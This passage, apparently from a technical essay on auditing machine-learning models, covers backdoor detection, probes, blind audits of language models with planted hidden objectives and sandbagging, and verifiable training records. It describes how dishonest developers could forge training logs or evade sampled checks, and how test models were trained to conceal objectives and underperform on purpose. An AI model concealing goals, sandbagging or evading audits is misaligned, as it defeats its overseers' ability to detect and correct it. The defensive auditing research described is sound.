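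The method assumes that one small, fixed pattern works on nearly every input, so an attacker can evade it by using a different kind of trigger. *Pick your Poison*, a 2023 study of data poisoning, gives the example of a trigger that looks like a natural reflection. According to the study, this trigger is hard to see but changes so many pixels that it would probably pass the size test even if the auditor reconstructed it. Wang, Mei and colleagues add in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that such methods fail on triggers like a change of image style. The signature backdoor described earlier has no fixed pattern, because every application needs a different signature.

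The size test also assumes that most categories have no trigger, so it can't work on a model with only two outcomes. Suppose the smallest change that gets everyone approved has size 2, and the smallest that gets everyone refused has size 50. The median is 26, both sizes are 24 away from it, and the index for each is 24/(1.4826 × 24), or 0.67. Any other two sizes give the same result, so the rule can never flag a loan model. An auditor would need to compare the sizes with something else, such as the sizes found in loan models the auditor had trained.

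If the search turns up a suspicious pattern, the auditor can test it on new applications. Suppose that adding 37 cents to the amount requested gets 99% of refused applicants approved. Then the claim that the model has no trigger is false, whatever the cause. That wouldn't prove that somebody planted the trigger, because the search can find a nearly perfect pattern for a category that nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one such pattern looked like an airplane, and the model classified images containing it as airplanes. On a loan form, the smallest change that gets everyone approved may be raising the stated income to a very high figure.

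A search that finds nothing shows only that one program found no unusually small pattern of one particular kind. It also provides no evidence about standing bias, because Model 1 in the earlier table, which rejects 30 of every 100 creditworthy women, could pass.

### Looking for clusters in activations

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to look for the poisoned examples instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker takes photographs of stop signs, adds a sticker to each and labels them as speed-limit signs. The network learns to classify them the same way as genuine speed-limit signs, but for a different reason, and this difference should show in the activations.

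The auditor trains a network on the suspect data, then runs every training example through it and records the activations in the last hidden layer. For each category, the auditor compresses each example's activations to about ten numbers and uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to split the examples into two clusters.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not any data is poisoned, so the auditor has to interpret them. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. Clean categories split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a category with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. Chen and colleagues got the best results from a slower check, in which they retrained the network without one of the clusters and used it to classify the removed examples. The new network mostly gave genuine examples the label they already had, but tended to put poisoned ones back in the category they came from.

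When 10% of each category was poisoned, clustering the network's activations correctly sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits into poisoned and genuine, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature. It also worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one category, although the clusters could have split by digit instead of by poisoning. The researchers suggest that the network didn't need to learn the difference between digits that shared a label.

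These conditions were favourable because poisoned examples made up about a tenth or more of the affected category, whereas an attacker can plant a trigger in a language model with 250 documents among many millions. Even in these tests, a common measure of how cleanly two clusters separate ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned categories and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so no cut-off would have sorted every category correctly. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and genuine examples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tried clustering on triggers that had arisen without poisoning, and many sets of clean images looked more suspicious than sets that contained the trigger.

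The biggest limitation is that the auditor must have the poisoned examples. A dishonest developer can leave them out of the data it hands over. Some attacks never create any, including the one that selects and orders genuine images and the one that tampers only with random numbers. Clustering would probably also miss the trigger in the honest bank example, where the model learned to approve requests with odd cents. Those borrowers did repay, so a network retrained without them would probably still classify most of them as good borrowers.

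### Reading a person's gender from activations

A language model that reads loan applications may pick up an applicant's gender from the text even if the form doesn't ask for it. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict such a property from the model's activations.

For *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), researchers trained probes on a version of Meta's Llama 2. They used artificial conversations in which they knew the user's attributes, such as gender. After the user's last message they added the words "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the 5,120 activations at the final word. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

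$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $\theta$ is the list of the probe's weights. The researchers fitted these weights on 80% of the conversations and tested the probe on the other 20%. Accuracy was between 94% and 98% for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

A probe that predicts a user's attributes from a model's activations may be picking up wording that goes with those attributes, rather than a picture the model has formed of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a simple classifier could predict the same attributes almost as well without a language model, using only counts of words, pairs of words and short strings of letters. The model may still have a picture of its user, but testing for it would require conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

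A model can also contain information that it does not use. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on requests written in styles associated with women or men, some signed with a woman's name and some with a man's.

A probe identified the gender of the name at most 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but changing the name had no effect on the model's answers. Writing style was easier to identify from the activations and did affect the answers. An auditor who relied on the probe alone might have wrongly concluded that the model discriminated by name.

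To find out whether a model uses gender, the auditor has to change the activations and see whether the decision changes. This is called steering, and the dashboard researchers trained a second set of probes for it. If shifting the activations from "man" to "woman" lowers the approval rate, that is much better evidence that the model uses gender than a probe's accuracy is.

A probe that fails to find gender in a model's activations is weak evidence that the model is fair. The information may be in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. The model may also disadvantage women without representing gender, for instance by refusing everyone who works part-time. A probe for gender will not reveal a bias against people from a particular postcode, because the auditor has to choose the property in advance and supply labelled examples.

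### Blind tests with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how well auditors do by planting a behaviour in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. That is encouraging, but a test with four teams and one model cannot establish a general success rate.

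Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test with an AI auditor. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviours with four different training methods. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

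| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus shifting activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The techniques in the second, third and fourth rows used a varied set of prompts from another language model. Without those prompts, they did no better than chat. None of the three requires access to the model's activations, but many commercial services would not allow these techniques.

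Tools that read or alter activations were less useful. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 points. One reason was that models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these false leads.

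None of the 14 behaviours was a bias about gender, ethnicity or another demographic characteristic. Two were political: a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to laws regulating AI. In one set of models, the auditor found the opposition to regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts when it used chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components that people can label, and in 14 with a second model trained to describe activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that don't need activations.

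A third behaviour was closer to a group gap. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, and none of the activation-based tools helped. Having the model write the user's messages exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which let the auditor compare how it treated different people.

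In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to fit its answers to the user's gender without revealing that it had this information. AI auditors then had to guess the gender, either from descriptions of the model's internal features or from its answers. This tests whether an auditor can uncover information a model has, not whether the model treats women worse.

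### False alarms

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the auditor would flag a harmless model. Ten guesses are also more than a regulator could reasonably make about a bank.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five language models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the two underperformers, using the models' answers and probes for deception. It found one but missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The probes pointed to one of the underperformers, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

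The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. It classified two of the five correctly, still below the 2.5 expected from random guessing. One team and five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the harmless models were designed to mislead. But a real model also has many odd behaviors, and an auditor has to decide which matter.

When hidden behaviours are rare, even a moderate rate of false alarms can mean that most flagged models do not have one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit catches 60% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will flag 6 models that have a hidden behaviour and 99 that do not. Of the 895 models that pass, 4 will have one, so passing only lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 1% to about 0.45%. A flag is more useful if it comes with a specific suspected behaviour that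 auditors can test for. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model favours Anthropic's staff can use ordinary output tests to measure any difference in how it treats them, and drop the suspicion if there is none.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a planned test of medical prediction models that addresses some of these weaknesses. The test includes controls with and without planted flaws, compares the AI auditor with simpler methods, and sets the judging rules before any run. The auditor sees only the models' predictions.

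Methods that detect planted behaviours may not detect biases that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than ordinary training, which would make their models unusually easy to audit.

### Recovering the order of the training data

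Doctorow knew of no way to work out the order of the training data from a finished model. Researchers have since found traces of that order, but not enough to reconstruct how the data was shuffled.

For *Fresh in memory*, researchers gave 16,000 famous people made-up names and divided them into six groups. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions and answers about one group after another, then trained probes on its activations as it read the names. The probes could tell the first group from the last more than 90% of the time on names they had not seen. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart. After 30 more epochs of training with all the groups mixed together, the probes were still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

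The probes could identify which large block of data a name came from, but not the position of each example. In a separate test, training covered every person in two stages, with different questions in each, and the probe had to identify the stage in which a particular question had appeared. It was only about 60% accurate, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. When the researchers mixed all six groups from the start, the probes did no better than chance.

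The probes also detect more than training order. Training again on an early group made it look like the most recent one, and training on a group for 15 epochs instead of 5 made it look more recent. To train the probes, the auditor would also need examples whose position in the training order was already known. The auditor might get around this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on new data in a known order and applying the resulting probe to the old data. The researchers suggest something similar but have not tried it.

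Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used a developer's record of the order of its training data to test whether a model came from that training run. A palimpsest is a page on which new writing covers older writing that is still partly visible. Language models similarly tend to retain recent training text better than earlier text. The researchers measured the probability a model assigned to each passage and calculated whether later passages tended to have higher probabilities. If the developer shuffled the data randomly and the model has no connection with that training run, any correlation is due to chance.

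The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, which may be why the earlier *Pythia* experiment found that order had little effect on memorisation. With up to a million passages, even correlations this small can be statistically convincing. The test needs access only to a model's outputs, and it still worked on most models that other people had fine-tuned. It also exposed an apparent error in a public record. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, supposedly trained on data with the duplicates removed, matched the order of the data with duplicates. The probability of so strong a match by chance was about 10<sup>−60</sup>.

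An auditor could use this test to check a training record, but a match would not show that every part of the record was accurate. Suppose a correct record gives a correlation of 0.05. If the developer's record misplaces a random 2% of the passages, the correlation falls to about 0.049. With a million passages the standard error is about 0.001, so the auditor could not reliably detect the difference, even knowing what the correlation should have been. Errors in a small part of the record could matter, because AdvOrder, the order that widened the gap between men and women, depended on the end of a single epoch.

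Without a log of the batch order, the auditor would have to choose among about 10<sup>2,779</sup> possible orders for a single epoch of 1,070 batches. The auditor may not need the exact order, since it could be enough to learn that most high-earning women came early in the last epoch. A probe that could tell whether a record came early or late with only 60% accuracy could reveal this if the auditor averaged its answers over several hundred such women's records. But nobody has shown that a probe can tell early from late within one epoch even that accurately for a small network trained on personal records.

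Kuditipudi and colleagues designed their test for a developer who has an honest record of the training order and suspects somebody else of copying the model, but in an audit the developer under suspicion supplies the record. A dishonest developer could compute the probability that the finished model assigns to each passage, then write a false record that places the more probable passages later, with enough noise to keep the correlation plausible. The test would then confirm an order that the developer never used. To rule this out, the auditor needs proof that the developer fixed the order before training began.

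## Checking the training run itself

To check how a developer trained a loan model, an auditor needs records that the developer could not have written afterwards to suit the result.

1. The developer settles the data, the code, the number of steps and which saved version of the model it will release, then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of all this. It can no longer swap records or change settings after seeing the result.
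2. Only then does a source outside the developer's control supply the seed. The developer cannot pick a seed that gives the gap it wants, or plant a backdoor through the random numbers.
3. The committed code turns the seed into the starting weights and the data order. A rigged order such as AdvOrder will differ from the one that an auditor computes from the seed.
4. The developer saves the model at regular intervals during training and publishes a fingerprint of each saved version. It cannot invent a history to fit the parts that the auditor later decides to check.
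5. After training, the auditor picks segments at random, reruns each from the saved model at its start, and compares the result with the saved model at its end. This exposes undisclosed data, altered updates and steps that never took place, provided they fall in a segment the auditor picked.
6. The auditor checks that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the last saved model is the one in use. The developer cannot submit one model for checking and deploy another.

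A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file. Changing one record changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint. So the bank can publish the fingerprint of its loan records while keeping the records private, and later show an auditor that it has not altered them.

The seed has to come after the commitment, so that the bank commits to its data before it can find out how the seed will affect the result. If the bank knew the seed first, it could leave out a different one of the 15,000 records each time, train a model on each version of the data, and commit to the version that gave the gap it wanted.

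### Who draws the seed

Proving that every training step was correct does not help rule out hidden bias if the developer chose the seed. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to earlier proofs of training, in which the developer picks the seed.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to get random numbers that a dishonest trainer cannot control. The party checking the model can supply them, which is easy for a bank that hires Snoogle to train its model. The trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly. Or several servers, at least one of them honest, can use a coin-flipping protocol to generate them jointly.

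In a simple version of such a protocol, each server chooses a secret number and publishes the number's fingerprint. Once all the fingerprints are published, the servers reveal their numbers and add them up, keeping only the last digits. The total is random if at least one of the numbers is, and the fingerprints stop anyone from changing a number after seeing the others. But whoever controls the last server to reveal can work out the total before anyone else and withhold that server's number if they don't like the result. The rules therefore have to treat a refusal to reveal as a failed run, not as a reason to draw again.

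A developer could also take its seed from a public source, such as the fingerprint of the next block in a blockchain. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) suggests using that fingerprint to decide which segments to rerun.

### Counting the runs that nobody sees

Even with these steps, a bank can select a seed by making 50 commitments, each with a trivial change in the settings, and receiving 50 seeds. It can then train 50 models and show the auditor only the one with the most extreme gap, and every step of that model's training run will pass the auditor's checks.

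The auditor therefore needs a list of every commitment, including those that the bank abandoned. In SciCheck, a public ledger keeps each training plan that a researcher posts and its verdict. The ledger doesn't record experiments run before the plan was posted. This omission matters little for seed selection, because practice runs can't show what a later draw will give. But they can show which recipe tends to produce a large gap, and a dishonest bank could commit to that recipe.

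A bank can still release the fairest of 50 models if it commits in advance to training 50 and releasing the one with the smallest gap on a stated test. The auditor then knows to measure that model again on new applicants. The bank also has to specify in advance which saved version it will release, because Ganesh and colleagues found that choosing among the last 50 epochs of one run gave them about as much freedom to pick a small gap as choosing among 50 runs.

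A developer could use a crash as an excuse to draw the seed again. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report by the company Gensyn on a language model that outsiders can audit, describes how to avoid this. The team had to restart training several times, so the run consists of seven pieces. After each restart they repeated some steps and got the same fingerprints as before, because the seed determined the order of all the data. Their program also skipped 10 of the 80,957 steps under a rule about abnormally large gradients. Such a rule belongs in the committed code, because otherwise a developer could drop inconvenient batches and call them faulty.

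Gensyn chose 42 as the seed. Programmers often use 42 by default, so a search over seeds seems unlikely, but the record doesn't rule out a search over other settings with the seed held at 42.

### How many segments to rerun

Rerunning the whole training run takes as much computation as the original. For a small loan model that may take only a few minutes, so the auditor should rerun all of it. Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks with 300,000 weights in 6 to 25 seconds. For larger models the auditor has to check only part of the run. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed verifying only some of the transitions between saved models, which gives a weaker guarantee.

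*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) turned the idea into a protocol. The verifier sorted the segments of each epoch by how far the weights had moved and reran those with the largest changes. A trainer who knows this rule can predict which segments are unlikely to be rerun and fake those. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed using such checks to enforce rules on large training runs, notes that later papers had already shown how to evade the original protocol. According to Nguyen and colleagues, attackers can construct records that pass verification using less computation than honest training would need.

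SciCheck picks segments at random instead. If a share $s$ of them is fake and the auditor reruns $k$, the chance that the run passes is at most

$$(1-s)^k.$$

If ten randomly drawn segments are checked, the formula predicts that a run that is one-tenth fabricated will pass up to 35% of the time. Catching 95% of such runs takes 29 segments. In the experiments, 31% to 49% of such runs passed a ten-segment check, somewhat more than the formula predicts, mostly because the draws happened to miss the fabricated part.

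The fabricated runs were hard to catch in any other way. Nguyen and colleagues also trained detectors on statistics of the gradients, such as their size and direction. Because the forger had copied these statistics from genuine training, the detectors rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

SciCheck would not catch AdvOrder, because the auditor reruns each segment with the batches listed in the trainer's own record, and a rigged order reproduces perfectly. If a public seed fixes the order, the auditor can compare the whole list with the correct one without training anything. A dishonest trainer would then have to record the correct order but train on a different one, which only a rerun can reveal. AdvOrder needs only the last of 300 epochs, so at least one of ten randomly chosen segments would land in that epoch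 about 3.3% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% would take roughly 900 draws.

The auditor can do much better by always rerunning the whole last epoch, which is 1/300 of the work, along with random segments from the rest. This relies on the finding that the latest batches determine the gap in small networks trained at a steady learning rate. For a large language model, no part of the run is known to be worth singling out. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of catching a single tampered segment, such as one that plants a backdoor, at 1.5% to 12% in their tests.

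Checking also requires storage. Each saved version of Gensyn's model, with the extra numbers needed to resume training, takes about 16 gigabytes, so saving one every 100 steps takes some 13 terabytes. *OVIG* (2026) makes the interval adjustable; longer segments need less storage but make it harder to locate a fault precisely. SciCheck saves space by announcing after each epoch which segments have been drawn for checking, so that the trainer can delete the rest. But once all ten segments have been drawn, the trainer knows that nobody will check the remaining epochs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest deciding independently for each segment whether to check it.

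### Different data, same step

A rerun can match the original training run even if the record names the wrong data. For instance, if a model has one weight $\theta$ and the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ for an example with value $x$, a batch with the values 1 and 5 has an average gradient of $\theta-3$, and so does a batch with 2 and 4. A developer who trained on the first batch can list the second, and the auditor's rerun will end at exactly the same weight.

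*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) called this forging. It dealt with companies that must delete a person's data and might falsely claim that a model never used a record. It questioned whether "trained without this record" is a well-defined property of a model, and suggested tighter restrictions on the training process to make forging harder.

Drawing the seed after the commitment is such a restriction, because the seed determines which records belong in each batch and the forger can no longer search for a convenient substitute. Even without this restriction, forging may leave traces. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that batches suitable for forging are extremely rare in realistic data, and that an auditor could detect the odd records with statistical tests.

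In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed that developers commit to a random seed in advance. They also used the fact that a model temporarily fits recent examples unusually well. If the training record places a passage just before a saved version of the model, that version should predict the passage better than comparable text. Their checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

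Donaghy and colleagues object that such evidence is only probabilistic and could miss a backdoor planted with a few examples. They are probably right about large models, given how few poisoned documents an attacker needs.

### When two machines disagree

An honest rerun can also fail to match, because computers round numbers. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since each sum rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into many parts, and different models of GPU combine the parts in different orders. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a 7-billion-parameter language model whose accuracy differed by up to nine percentage points depending on the hardware and how many requests it processed at once.

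The auditor can allow for this by setting a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure how far the rerun ends from the saved weights, divided by how far the weights moved during the segment. They set the limit at ten times the largest error in reruns of the auditor's own training, with a small minimum. For their image network, the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At the upper end, a segment could pass even if the rerun missed the saved weights by most of the distance the weights had moved. One fabricated segment passed because the first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a dishonest provider could hide harmful changes within such margins.

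Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance. Its software library, first described in *Verde* (2025), performs every calculation in a fixed order on all supported processors. The company used it to train a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs over 27.8 days. Anyone can rerun a step on a single machine, even a laptop with an Apple chip, and should get the same result to the last bit.

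Donaghy and colleagues say this kind of training takes about five times as long as ordinary optimised training. That comparison leaves out the fingerprints, which the real run computed at every step. With them, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens a second, 6.7 times slower than the ordinary version's 1,136,000. The model also used coarser arithmetic to save time, and its loss ended about 0.2 higher than that of a conventionally trained copy.

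Checking the result is slow too. A typical step took 48 GPUs 28 seconds, so a single GPU of the same kind would need at least 22 minutes to rerun it. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will share the work. If 80,957 people each reran one step chosen at random, about 37% of the steps would still go unchecked, so somebody would have to assign the steps. The auditors would also depend on Gensyn's proprietary library.

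Training runs may become easier to reproduce. *Hawkeye* imitates NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, so the developer can train at full speed and leave the slower computation to the auditor. It covers only matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. Deterministic training is therefore possible for the largest models, but outsiders would still need DeepSeek's data and code, and probably its type of hardware, to repeat a step.

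### Proofs that need no rerun

A bank may refuse to show an auditor its customers' records or its model. A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the bank prove that the committed algorithm, applied to the committed data, produced the committed model, without revealing the data or the weights. The proof represents the calculation in whole numbers, so differences in how machines round don't affect it.

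The difficulty with a proof of training is the time it takes to produce. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates one for logistic regression, and *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates one for an image network. Newer systems, including those in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), handle language models but prove only LoRA fine-tuning, not the original training. The figures for zkLoRA come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review that shares an author with the zkLoRA paper.

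| | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training a logistic regression | Under 10 minutes, plus about an hour of preparation |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One step, 10 million weights | 15 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step, model with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |

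Checking a proof is quick, taking 0.13 seconds in Abbaszadeh and colleagues' work. But proving each step takes 15 minutes, so a run of 300 epochs with 1,070 batches each would take nine years to prove. Proving time depends on more than the network's size, since *zkDL* (2023) needed less than a second per step for a different network with about 10 million weights. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a LoRA step on the larger models takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Ten thousand such steps would take 14 to 29 days to prove, which a bank might accept for an important model. The proof would cover only the fine-tuning, not any bias or trigger in the original weights.

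For simple models there is a way around both the cost and the seed. The loss of a logistic regression is bowl-shaped, normally with a single lowest point $\theta^*$ that depends only on the data and the settings. Tan and colleagues prove that the trained weights lie close to that point and ignore how the trainer got there. A standard inequality shows why this can be cheap:

$$\|\theta-\theta^*\|\le\frac{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}{\mu},$$

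where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the loss. The verifier needs one gradient at the final weights, however many steps came before. In the earlier example with two batches, the combined loss was lowest at −0.50, and training settled at −0.62 or −0.46 depending on the order. The gradient there is $4\theta+2$ and the curvature is 4, so the bound gives distances of 0.12 and 0.04. An auditor who allowed 0.05 would reject the first model and accept the second. A bank that uses logistic regression could limit the influence of seed and order in this way, but a neural network has no single lowest point to compare with.

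Other proofs certify a property of the model without checking its training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof of this kind, despite having "proof of training" in its full title. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses test inputs, and the developer proves how the model scores on them. The score can be the difference in loss between two groups. The developer cannot adjust the model to the test, because the commitment comes first.

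Liang and colleagues estimated a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds for one input of 512 tokens, for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. They added up separate measurements of each operation, so a complete proof may take longer. At that speed, testing 4,800 men and 4,800 women would take one GPU about five to seven days. For a bank that has promised a small gap and wants to keep its model secret, such a test is more relevant than a proof of every training step.

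### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program running inside. A developer could train a model there and show the auditor the signed statement instead of a proof or a rerun.

Protection of this kind is available on GPUs as well as ordinary processors. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that it made language models run only 1% to 3% slower when well configured, but 30% to 40% slower with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, so an independent measurement would be welcome. The slowdown also grew with the amount of encrypted traffic between GPUs. Training on many GPUs involves a lot of such traffic, so the 1% to 3% figure may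 not apply there.

On older equipment, the protected area can do just the sensitive part of the work. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on training with noise added for privacy, the protected area holds the random numbers and the model, while an unprotected GPU computes the gradients. The protected area recomputes a random sample of the gradients to catch cheating.

Hardware that generates its own random numbers would satisfy Goldwasser and colleagues' second option, but a developer could still run the same program 50 times and show the auditor only one of the 50 signed statements. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, as Xia and colleagues point out. And the suspected company may keep the machine in its own building, where it could physically tamper with it.

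### What European law asks for

Doctorow's complaint that European regulation overlooked the order of the data also applies to the AI Act as adopted. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for possible biases. A bank could meet all these requirements and still order the training data in the last epoch as AdvOrder does.

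The technical documentation required by Annex IV comes closer. It must describe the training methods, the main design choices, and where the data came from and how the developer selected them, and it must include dated and signed test reports. A regulator could reasonably expect it to mention that the developer shuffles the data. But the annex doesn't require the seed, the actual order, the saved intermediate models or the number of discarded runs. The automatic logs that the Act requires elsewhere record how the system operates, not how it was trained.

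Authorities can demand the training data, and also the source code if documents and tests have proved insufficient. With both, they could retrain a small model. But without the random seed, they would get a different model and could not tell whether the difference came from chance or tampering.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Standard-setters therefore have some time to add seeds and data order to their documentation standards, although the text of the Act does not require them to.

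### A verified run can still produce a biased model

If a bank follows all six steps and the auditor finds nothing wrong, that strongly supports the clean-training claim, as far as the stated recipe goes. But a run can pass the audit and still have an unusually large gap by chance. If the recipe gives gaps that average 6 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, about one properly drawn seed in eleven will give a gap above 8.

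The recipe may be the problem. If the bank commits to the 1,200 loans whose totals match its full records, every rerun will reproduce a model that refuses loans to women who work part-time. The reruns will also match if the committed code sorts the last epoch, and only someone who reads the code will notice. Goldwasser and colleagues make a related point about outsourcing. Verification works when the bank writes the recipe and Snoogle only supplies computing power. It is much less useful when the bank hires Snoogle for its expertise, because Snoogle then writes the recipe too.

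Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit does not remove bias, but their claim that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" goes too far. The auditor can be certain which text Gensyn's model was trained on, but the experiments on subliminal learning showed that training data can pass on a trait that no reader would find in it. About 80% of the text came from web pages. If somebody had planted 250 poisoned documents among them, an exact rerun would reproduce the resulting backdoor.

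## Reducing bias without first finding it

A verified training run can still leave a risk of a backdoor or a large gap between groups. A bank can sometimes reduce that risk without knowing whether its model has either problem, by limiting the influence of chance during training or by processing applications in a way that stops a backdoor's trigger from working.

### Models that do not depend on order

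Logistic regression normally has a single best set of weights, and adding a penalty on large weights guarantees it. With $x_i$ for the fields of application $i$, and $y_i$ equal to +1 if the borrower repaid and −1 otherwise, the loss over $N$ records is then

$$L(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i}\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Shuffling the records does not change the sum. The loss is also strictly convex, so halfway between any two different sets of weights it is lower than the average of their losses. Two sets therefore cannot tie for the lowest loss, because the point halfway between them would have a lower loss. Without the penalty, ties could occur. For example, if a form recorded income in two identical columns, the model could split the weight between them in any way without changing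 the loss.

The bank also has to reach the minimum. SGD with a fixed learning rate only gets near it, so the bank should finish with a method that uses all the records at every step. An auditor can then refit the model with different software and starting weights and should get the same result, apart from rounding. The bound given earlier for proofs of training puts the weights within 10<sup>−6</sup> of the minimum when the gradient has size 10<sup>−8</sup> and $\lambda$ is 0.01. Only applicants almost exactly at the threshold could get a different decision from the auditor's model.

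However, logistic regression misses patterns that depend on combinations of fields, such as the one in the earlier table of 1,200 selected loans. If those loans were representative of the bank's customers, logistic regression would approve everyone, and 20% would default. A model that can learn combinations would refuse women who work part-time, which would lower the default rate to 17% but also exclude 130 women who would have repaid.

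The bank could add a column that marks part-time women, which keeps the loss convex and lets logistic regression find the same pattern. It can't add one for every combination of twenty fields, since there are over a million. The accuracy it gives up depends on how much such combinations matter in its records. It can measure this by training both kinds of model and comparing them on new applicants.

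A repeatable model can still be unfair. In the Boston mortgage experiment on d-hacking, logistic regression had the largest average gap of the four model types. The bank still chooses the columns, the penalty and the records.

The penalty does limit the effect of any one record. At the minimum, the gradients from all the records and the penalty cancel out. If the bank scales the fields so that no application's list of numbers has length above 1, deleting one record leaves an imbalance of at most $2/(N-1)$. Because the curvature is at least $\lambda$, the weights then move by at most

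$$\frac{2}{\lambda(N-1)}.$$

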